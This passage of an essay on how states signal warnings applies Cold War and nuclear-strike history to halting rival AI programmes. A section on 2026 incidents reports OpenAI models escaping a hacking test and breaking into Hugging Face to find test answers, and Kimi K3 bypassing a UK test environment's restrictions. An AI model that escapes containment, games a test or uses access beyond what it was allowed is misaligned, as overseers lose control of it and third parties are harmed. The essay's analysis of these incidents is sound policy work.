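Nobody told Moscow any of this. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, met Nixon a week into the alert, and apparently neither of them mentioned it. Historians know little about what the Soviet military saw, and no known Soviet document ties the alert to Vietnam. Neither Moscow nor Hanoi changed its policy on the war. Sagan and Suri called the alert "the worst of all worlds", both ineffective and dangerous.

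The Soviet Union could explain unusual activity among American bombers in other ways. It had fought China on their shared border in March 1969 and had hinted at attacking Chinese nuclear sites, so Soviet leaders could reasonably have taken an alert as a warning to leave China alone. Some historians think this may have been its purpose. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the State Department's own historians could not give a definitive account of the alert, despite full access to the secret records. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know why he was carrying it out. Soviet analysts therefore had little chance of working out what it meant.

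According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, commanders resisted or ignored some White House instructions and carried out others more vigorously than asked, depending on what suited their own organisations. Air force routine therefore partly determined what Soviet radar could pick up.

Nixon's staff seem to have relied on the nuclear alert alone to show what he wanted and how far he would go, and it showed neither. A signal about AI would have more competing explanations than a nuclear alert. If China stopped exporting a mineral that chip makers need, Washington would first suspect a trade dispute, since the two countries have used such restrictions as bargaining tools for years. If the United States moved submarines, Beijing would think of Taiwan. The sender therefore needs to explain the act, privately if necessary, and give the same explanation to the officials who will carry it out. A trade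 ministry that did not know the purpose of an embargo might grant exemptions to favoured exporters, and the receiver would notice them.

### Shows of force on land, at sea and in the air

Nixon's use of bombers may have been a further weakness. Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, studied 210 cases of *compellence*, meaning threats intended to make another state do something or stop something it is already doing. Threats backed by air demonstrations were less likely to succeed than those backed by land or naval demonstrations. Demanding a halt to an AI programme would also be compellence.

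Post argues that using aircraft is cheaper and loses fewer lives than using other forces, commits a leader less at home, adds little to the risk of a clash and barely changes who would win a war. A government can send bombers past a coastline in the morning and have them home by evening, whereas an army camped on a border is expensive to keep there, embarrassing to withdraw and likely to get into a fight. The government receiving the signal may therefore take aircraft as evidence that the sender would rather not do more.

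The finding is plausible but not settled. Post's earlier thesis, *Strength in Signals* (2014), found land, naval and air demonstrations equally effective. Leaders may send aircraft mainly to crises that matter less to them. If so, the aircraft did not cause the failures, but a receiver that knew this habit would still be right to take aircraft as a sign of weaker interest. In the thesis, larger sunk costs did not affect the outcome, but a demonstration that tied the sender's hands made the target more likely to comply. This agrees with the worked example, in which a sunk cost could not show which state would fight.

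Governments now have many more tools like Post's aircraft. They can probe a network, move a satellite or jam a signal for an hour at little expense and without endangering anyone. A state that wants to show concern about AI without much risk will be tempted to use these tools, but the receiver would probably discount such signals because they are cheap and safe to send. Soldiers stationed abroad for months, or visible trade losses for the sender's own companies, would be harder to dismiss.

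### Able Archer, a message that nobody sent

In November 1983, staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In its scenario, Soviet forces had invaded western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. NATO held similar exercises every year. It did not mean this one as a threat, and President Reagan and other senior figures stayed out of it to make that clear. But it came at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

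Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. He recalled an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that Washington might accidentally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", though it admitted the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. Nate Jones, who published a collection of documents on the episode in 2016, takes a similar view.

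The historian Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Nearly all the evidence for a scare comes from Gordievsky or from Western reports of what Moscow supposedly felt, and no copy of the telegram has turned up. The archives of the Soviet Union's allies suggest that the Warsaw Pact understood the exercise well. East German officers knew the script beforehand, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders held an emergency meeting over the airliner, but their first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business.

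Miles has the better case about the leaders, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The evidence about local commanders is more worrying. In 2021 the State Department released a memorandum in which Leonard Perroots, the senior American air intelligence officer in Europe in 1983, described Soviet units in East Germany loading nuclear bombs onto some aircraft. The two accounts are compatible if commanders took precautions that never interested the leaders in Moscow. In that case, an unintended message might have caused an accident without reaching any leader.

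The KGB was also trying to build a system, known as RYaN, to detect a surprise attack from indices, details that a government preparing for war would find hard to hide. Analysts proposed watching for full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums packing away their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. They were still arguing about what to include in 1983, and the final list of 292 items came only in 1986. Some officers thought the project a waste of time. But Gordievsky said that KGB offices abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, so the system could have filled up with coincidences that looked like preparations for war.

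An intelligence agency watching for automated AI research would probably compile a similar list, and ordinary company decisions would repeatedly match items on it. A laboratory might stop publishing to protect a product, or cancel foreign visits after a theft, and to an outsider both would look like preparations for a secret breakthrough. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University says that some AI signals are unintentional, and that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to judge the technology. A deliberate warning would have to be distinguishable from these routine actions and unintended signals.

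Companies can also undercut a warning without meaning to. CSET argues that AI commitments are more believable when public and private leaders send compatible messages. If Beijing told Washington that automated research threatened China's survival while Chinese laboratories advertised their progress towards it, American officials would conclude that China wanted to catch up. China could back its warning with evidence that is hard to fake by restraining its own laboratories, since it would be giving up part of what it could gain from the race. That restraint would also leave China worse off if Washington ignored the warning.

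### Finding out whether the warning arrived

Zhou never saw Webb's circular, so he could not correct it. Nixon could not tell whether Moscow had noticed the alert, misunderstood it or dismissed it, and each would have called for a different next step. A sender can reduce this uncertainty by asking the receiver to repeat the warning in its own words, including which laboratory the sender means, which step it objects to and what would satisfy it. Washington and Beijing could use the channel they agreed to open in September for this, although it would work better if they had practised such exchanges beforehand. CSET suggests including costly signals in tabletop exercises and in dialogues with competitors.

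The receiver may refuse to repeat a demand, since doing so can look like accepting that the other side had a right to make it. The sender would then have to judge from the receiver's behaviour whether the message had arrived. It probably had if the receiver's president summoned the heads of the laboratories or its military began guarding data centres.

A government can take a warning seriously and still not change course. Ovodenko shows that American officials grew steadily more worried about China during the first half of October 1950, so the warnings were having some effect. But on 9 October the Joint Chiefs instructed MacArthur to keep fighting if Chinese troops appeared, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. If Beijing had seen that order, it would have known that a clearer message was unlikely to help.

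Confirming a warning also takes time, which Zhou did not allow. Panikkar reckoned that American troops could have crossed the parallel six hours before India was able to act. An exchange over AI would be even slower, because the receiver's leaders would need to consult companies about work that few officials understand. A sender that expects an answer should give its warning weeks before it would have to act.

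## Demonstrating a capability or a danger without an attack

A government usually has to give up an advantage to show a rival something rather than just tell it. If Zhou Enlai had let American aircraft photograph the Chinese army assembling in Manchuria in 1950, he might have convinced Washington that China would fight in Korea. But if the warning had still failed, the army would have lost the advantage of surprise.

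A state that fears a rival's AI programme could show three things without hurting anyone. It could show its own strength, for instance by unveiling an AI system as good as the rival's. It could show that it can disable the rival's programme, for instance by proving that its agents had entered a data centre and left everything running. Or it could show that the technology endangers both states, for instance with evidence that an AI system had escaped its developer's control.

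A display of strength may persuade the receiver that it cannot count on winning, but it may also make the receiver race harder. Proof that the sender could disable the receiver's AI programme makes continuing it look less worthwhile. Both are only indirect evidence of resolve. A state that would do better in a war has more reason to fight one, but a bluffer with a real capability can display it as easily as a state that would use it. Evidence of a shared danger can persuade the receiver whatever the sender's resolve, because the receiver has its own reasons to avoid a disaster.

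### The atomic demonstration that never happened

The best-known argument about a harmless demonstration concerned the atomic bomb in 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, and seven of them, led by James Franck, wrote a reply within days.

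In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) thought that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and that only an international agreement could then protect American cities. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to destroy the trust that such an agreement would need. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) reproduces, they proposed showing the weapon "before the eyes of representatives of all United Nations", in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could use it on Japan later if its allies and its own public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

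The demonstration was therefore meant for the Soviet Union and other future rivals as much as for Japan. The Franck Report did not expect it to work by itself. Without an agreement, the report warned, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". If the government thought an agreement was out of reach, the report saw every reason to delay the start of that race and lengthen the American lead.

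Compton forwarded the report to Stimson's office with a note. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton objected that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would bring. It is unclear whether Stimson ever saw the report.

Compton also sat on the committee's scientific panel with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 16 June the Scientific Panel (1945) wrote that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It admitted that scientists disagreed and claimed no special competence in political or military questions. The panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee endorsed the panel's view on 21 June,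 according to a US government history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office.

The panel's letter gave no detailed reasons. Most of the reasons historians cite come from a short discussion over lunch on 31 May and an article Stimson published in 1947. They include the risks that the bomb would fail in front of its audience, and that the Japanese would shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the target area. Stimson added that the United States "had no bombs to waste". Oppenheimer could not think of a display spectacular enough, and in 1954 he recalled the panel's doubt that setting off a bomb "as a firecracker over a desert" would impress anyone.

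The risk of failure was a serious objection in June, but much less so after the first test explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July. Bombs were still scarce in early August, when the United States had two ready and expected a third later that month. A demonstration would have used half of its supply for about the next two weeks. Scientists outside the panel were also divided. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago on 12 July, 39 favoured an explosion in the United States in front of Japanese representatives, while 69 preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

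Events in Tokyo support Oppenheimer's doubt. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, Japan's government sent scientists to find out whether the weapon was atomic. On 9 August, as Soviet troops invaded Manchuria and a second bomb fell on Nagasaki, the six men who directed the war were still evenly split over surrender terms. One of them, Admiral Toyoda, doubted that the Americans had many more bombs. An explosion on an empty island would have been easier to dismiss than the destruction of a city.

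Historians still disagree about which shock mattered most. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which makes it look even less likely that a demonstration would have worked. Sadao Asada gives more weight to the bomb, partly because it let Japan's army blame defeat on science and so lose less face. An uninhabited test site might have provided the same excuse, but only to leaders who were already looking for one. Barton Bernstein argues that the Americans never searched hard for alternatives because they saw no strong reason to avoid using the bomb. If he is right, the panel's brief answer is little evidence of how well a carefully planned demonstration might have worked.

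The Franck committee's prediction about the Soviet Union held up better. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies. The destruction of Hiroshima gave him more reason to want a bomb of his own, and two weeks later he put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of building one.

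A year later the United States did hold a demonstration of sorts. In July 1946 it exploded two bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll and invited foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union. The first bomb missed its aiming point by more than 600 metres and sank only five ships, which disappointed many spectators. Washington was proposing international control of atomic energy at the same time, and a writer in *Pravda* said the tests had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament. People around the world had already seen photographs of Hiroshima, so Bikini is a poor test of the demonstration Franck had wanted. It does show that a display of strength can undermine an offer to give that strength up.

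### Revealing a capability uses some of it up

The atomic bomb was unusual in that nobody in 1945 could defend against it even after seeing it demonstrated. Many modern capabilities work only while the other side is unaware of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, a 2017 essay by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but has not yet told anyone. A weapon cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but revealing it may let the rival find a way around it.

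Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain by revealing them, under two conditions: the state could replace the capability if it lost it, and the rival may not be able to develop a countermeasure.

An example with invented numbers shows why a sender that reveals one way into a rival's AI programme may need another. Suppose the receiver would lose 40 by halting its programme and 80 if the sender sabotaged it successfully. The receiver is sure the sender would sabotage the programme if it could, but puts the chance that it can at 10 percent. The expected loss from continuing is 8, so the receiver continues. The sender then proves that it has a way into the programme. The receiver closes it and puts the chance that the sender has another at 30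 percent. The expected loss is now 24, so the receiver still continues, with better defences than before. If the sender then reveals a second, unrelated way in, the receiver may raise its estimate of the chance that the sender has yet another to 60 percent. Its expected loss from continuing would then be 48, more than the 40 it would lose by halting, so it halts.

A sender with only one way into the receiver's systems loses that capability by demonstrating it. A sender with several can reveal one and keep the others, but the receiver cannot count the ones it has not seen, and a bluffer with only one would also claim to have more.

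A state gives up less by revealing that it can exploit a weakness if the weakness takes a long time to fix. A company can often repair a software flaw within days, while moving or rebuilding a vulnerable site takes years. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, which showed that it could do the same to American ones in similar orbits. The United States could not quickly change how its satellites flew, so China gave up little by revealing this. But Beijing took 12 days to confirm the test, and foreign analysts argued over whether it was a warning, a push for a treaty on space weapons or simply an engineering test that went ahead before the diplomats were ready. Washington later spent more on protecting its satellites and shot down one of its own in 2008, officially because of the toxic fuel on board. The Chinese test also did harm by leaving thousands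 of pieces of debris in orbit.

A government can sometimes reveal a capability without revealing how it works. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses American stealth aircraft as case studies, including the F-117, a fighter that was hard to see on radar. It had been in service for about five years when the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988 with one blurred photograph. In another of the paper's cases, the Homing Overlay Experiments of 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead in flight. Congressional auditors later found that the Army had prepared to blow up the target in early tests if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would mistake a miss for a hit. The interceptors did not come close enough for the Army to use the trick, and it had dropped the plan before the last test, which succeeded. A rival that knows this history will ask whether an impressive AI demonstration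 was staged.

Revealing a capability can also help a rival build it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues raise this concern in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. It applies strongly to AI, where a competitor can learn where to spend its computing power just from knowing that something is possible.

A crisis changes a state's reasons for revealing or keeping a secret capability. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds three situations in which a state might reveal one: as a substitute for military action, to make a dangerous contest of nerve less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state falling behind in AI could be in all three at once. It would also be hurt most by losing a working means of sabotage, so it will probably keep the secret if it expects its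 warning to fail.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 came closer to a demonstration of danger than anything before them, though no government planned them as one. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) writes in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions to measure their hacking ability but had not given them direct internet access. By Zhong's account, the models got out through a security flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and entered its servers to look for it. Zhong compares them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

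OpenAI called the break-in unprecedented. According to Zhong, the company acknowledged that it had never before confirmed a case of a model escaping a controlled test on its own and carrying out a cyberattack.

The danger extends to Chinese models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The article adds that Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

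The Hugging Face break-in is more credible evidence than a staged demonstration would be, because companies do not usually gain by admitting that they lost control of a product. OpenAI's admission is therefore close to what Jervis called an index. But both incidents are only modest evidence of the larger danger. A model that breaks out of a test to complete its task is pursuing the task recklessly, which is some way from seeking power over people. A sceptical official could accept every detail and conclude that the testers needed better security.

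### Whether the evidence moved either government

Some steps that look like reactions to the incidents came before them. The Straits Times article, a Reuters report, notes that Chinese regulators included a loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework in September 2024 and issued rules on AI agents in May 2026. Trump and Xi had also agreed that May to begin official talks on AI (the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). The incidents probably did influence the channel that the two leaders agreed to open in September, since it is meant to handle AI incidents. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are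 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The clearest change in China was in its language. On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on meeting the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website (求是网, 2026) repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

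*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

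In the essay, Qing asks for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say where they should lie or call for slowing down. Qing also criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. A sender hoping to persuade Beijing that automated AI research is dangerous could now cite the Party's own journal for half of its argument, but would still have to make the case that China should stop something.

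Washington has moved about as far. In September Trump said that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need for a slowdown (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). On 19 November he opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". Around the same time his government imposed new curbs on AI chips (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI went further than their government, announcing in September that they would slow their own work.

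### A warning, or proof that the race is worth winning

The same incident can lead an official worried about accidents to see software that its makers could not contain, and one worried about war to see software that can break into a well-defended company without anyone directing it. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Chen was worried about what the United States might do with such models, and that worry gives a government a reason to want its own.

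In Zhong Yan's commentary, by contrast, the danger comes from the rival's carelessness. Zhong blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on American policy, which leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. A government that reasons this way will feel safer if its own companies lead.

Evidence of a shared danger can persuade a government to halt only if that government also expects its rival to halt, and the evidence does not create that expectation. Suppose that a government would lose 40 by halting and 1,000 from a loss of control, and that its programme has a 5 percent chance of causing one. Halting avoids an expected loss of 50, so the government should halt even if nobody threatens it. But if it believes that its rival would soon build the same system with the same 5 percent risk, it would lose 40 by halting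 without reducing the risk. If it thinks the rival is more careless, halting makes the danger worse.

China's reaction to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows how easily the message gets lost. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down for safety and asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026)). China's foreign ministry called the warning fearmongering (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)), and an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)). A longer article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), made the better point that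 the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

No one can know how Beijing would have received the argument for slowing down if it had come without the request about chips, but the request gave Chinese officials an easy reason to ignore the argument. A sender that wants its evidence believed should present it separately from any demand that would leave the sender ahead.

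The receiver would find evidence from its own laboratories harder to dismiss. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that Chinese systems carry the same risks as American ones, and that companies and researchers in the two countries need direct ways to share safety information. The British institute could give Moonshot its full record of how Kimi K3 got round the restrictions. That would raise again the problem Green and Long describe, because a detailed record of the escape might also help someone train a model to break into other systems. It would be safer for the American and Chinese governments to agree on a test and each run it privately on its own country's models. Chinese officials would then have little reason to suspect an American motive behind a failure they had seen in their own test.

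## Limited attacks meant as messages

Washington and Beijing would need months to agree on a shared test, and a government that thinks it has only weeks may consider destroying something instead. A *demonstration strike* is a small attack meant to change what the victim expects to happen next. The attacker leaves most of the victim's programme intact and relies on the threat to the rest.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) explains how such an attack might work. An army can drive defenders off a hill without their agreement, which Schelling called brute force. To make its enemy surrender, it needs the enemy to agree, so it has to make the enemy fear the alternative, which he called coercion. Giving way cannot undo past damage, so the damage persuades only as evidence of worse to come. This is why he wrote that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve".

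An attacker sending a message has to name its condition and keep the means to do much more harm, because a victim that has already lost everything has nothing to save by complying. Even then, the victim sees the explosion before it hears the explanation and may respond as if a first strike had begun.

Schelling's example of a well-judged reprisal should make a sender cautious. In August 1964, after reports that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, President Johnson sent aircraft to bomb the boats' bases and an oil depot. Schelling admired how closely the punishment fitted the offence, which made it easy to understand. But the second attack almost certainly never happened, so the bombing punished Hanoi partly for something it had not done. Over the following months Hanoi sent regular army units south, the opposite of what Washington wanted.

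### Sabotage that hides itself

Secrecy usually keeps covert sabotage from sending the same message, though sabotage can seem gentler than an open attack. Stuxnet was a computer worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted it. The worm made some of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and the worm probably broke many of them.

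Iran's centrifuges were an old design and often failed on their own. According to David Sanger of *The New York Times*, who described the operation in 2012, its planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and Iran dismissed some of its staff. If the attackers had announced themselves, Iran would have looked for the worm and removed it. They could damage the plant for months only because Iran did not know it was under attack, so the damage could not serve as a warning.

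Iran learned that someone had infiltrated its most sensitive plant after security researchers found the Stuxnet worm in 2010. The discovery could show Iran that the attackers were hostile and skilled, but they had never made a demand that Iran could meet. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. It also built up its own hacking forces, which American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks.

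Sabotage is even easier to hide in an AI programme. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on some 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. A company that loses a few more training runs than usual will ask its engineers to investigate, and they may never think to alert the government.

The saboteur could wait until the damage was done and then privately claim responsibility. But any government could claim credit for an accident, so the saboteur would need to offer proof, such as details that only it could know. Those details would help the victim block the route the saboteur had used.

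### Osirak, 1981

States have bombed rivals' nuclear programmes several times, and these raids are the closest precedents for an attack on an AI programme. The attackers mostly wanted to destroy the target, so in Schelling's terms the raids were brute force, but each one also affected what the victim believed and did next.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel boasted about the raid almost at once (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009, *The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility*). Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. Every government in the region could understand that warning, but Iraq could not easily comply with it because it had been building the reactor openly, under international inspection.

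*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on material that became available after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, finds that the raid had mixed effects. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, describes Iraq's nuclear work before 1981 as drifting. The work might have provided some of the technology for a bomb, but Iraq had not organised it to make one, and the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists later said the staff grew from about 400 people to about 7,000.

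Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. But the programme, although grossly inefficient, still brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within a decade. It ended because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, which had nothing to do with Osirak. The argument that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb assumes that Iraq was already hurrying to build one, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that it began to hurry because of the raid.

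*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly concludes from the wider record that a precise attack may halt a programme for a while but can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. That risk is serious for AI because a government could move its researchers and their best ideas into secret laboratories within weeks, even though large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

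### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel handled its next raid very differently. In 2007 it discovered that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. President George W. Bush wanted to coerce Syria by exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with the threat of force in the background. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert thought this would give President Bashar al-Assad time to stall, so he chose brute force, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the site on 6 September.

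Olmert and his ministers knew that Syria might retaliate, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012), which reconstructs their private debate from interviews with some two dozen Israeli and American officials. To lower the risk, Israel said nothing publicly about the strike. Bush later wrote that Olmert wanted to avoid backing Syria into a corner, and a former Olmert aide confirmed this (The Forward, *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*). Syria denied that it had a reactor and cleared away the ruins. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits the silence with sparing Assad a public humiliation and preventing a larger conflict.

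Assad could still draw conclusions in private. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the raid reinforced Israeli deterrence by showing that Syria could keep few secrets and could not protect even its most sensitive sites. Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to say why. When Israel admitted the raid in 2018, the Syrian government stayed silent, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence*.

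Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is the best example of a violent act that the victim understood and did not retaliate against. But Assad also wanted silence, because complaining about the raid would have meant explaining the reactor. The owner of a commercial data centre has nothing to hide, and thousands of customers would notice its loss. If the receiver's leaders called the explosion an accident, they would have to persuade the company, its insurers and anyone with a satellite photograph. An attacker could hope for the same silence only if it struck a laboratory that the receiver was keeping secret.

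### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 came closer to carrying a message. Israel struck nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists from 13 June, two days before a planned round of talks between Washington and Tehran. On 22 June American bombers hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump announced that they had been destroyed, told Iran to make peace and warned that many other targets remained. This fit Schelling's advice to name a condition and keep a threat in reserve.

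At first this seemed to work. Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Outsiders now had to guess how much of this uranium Iran had and where it was, which they had roughly known before the attack.

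On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June, but fighting resumed, Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, and the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out in August. In November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported new talks that might avert another major round of fighting.

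A year after the first strikes, the nuclear dispute was still about Iran's enriched uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft memorandum required Iran to at least dilute it. Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Iran was also refusing to let inspectors visit the sites bombed in 2025.

The second war had causes besides the first, and some governments think the 2025 strikes set Iran back a year or more. But for a sender worried about AI, the loss of information may matter more than the delay. If a rival attacked an American laboratory, the company would probably stop publishing figures like OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, and Washington would be unlikely to accept inspections. The attacker would then know less about the programme it feared, and would have to decide whether to attack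 again based on its worst guesses.

### The data centres in the Gulf

The war of 2026 also brought the first deliberate military strikes on commercial data centres. Iran answered the attack of 28 February with missiles and drones aimed at Israel, American bases and targets in the Gulf states. Its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

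Iran's Fars news agency gave a different account of Bahrain, saying that Iran had chosen that site deliberately to find out what role such data centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the damaged sites handled any military work.

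RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests three motives that could have operated together: to frighten investors away from the Gulf states, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war's effects. Because Iran could not count on harming any military system, RUSI concludes that the strikes served mostly as a message to everyone who supports American military power.

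According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the damage took two of the three groups of data centres in AWS's UAE region offline for more than 24 hours, and banks, ride-hailing services and payment companies across the Gulf lost service. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers to move their work to other regions and waived its charges in the UAE region for all of March.

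Six months later, in September, AWS had still not repaired everything. It said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE data center groups, and its Bahrain region was in effect still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups. Others had lost their data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

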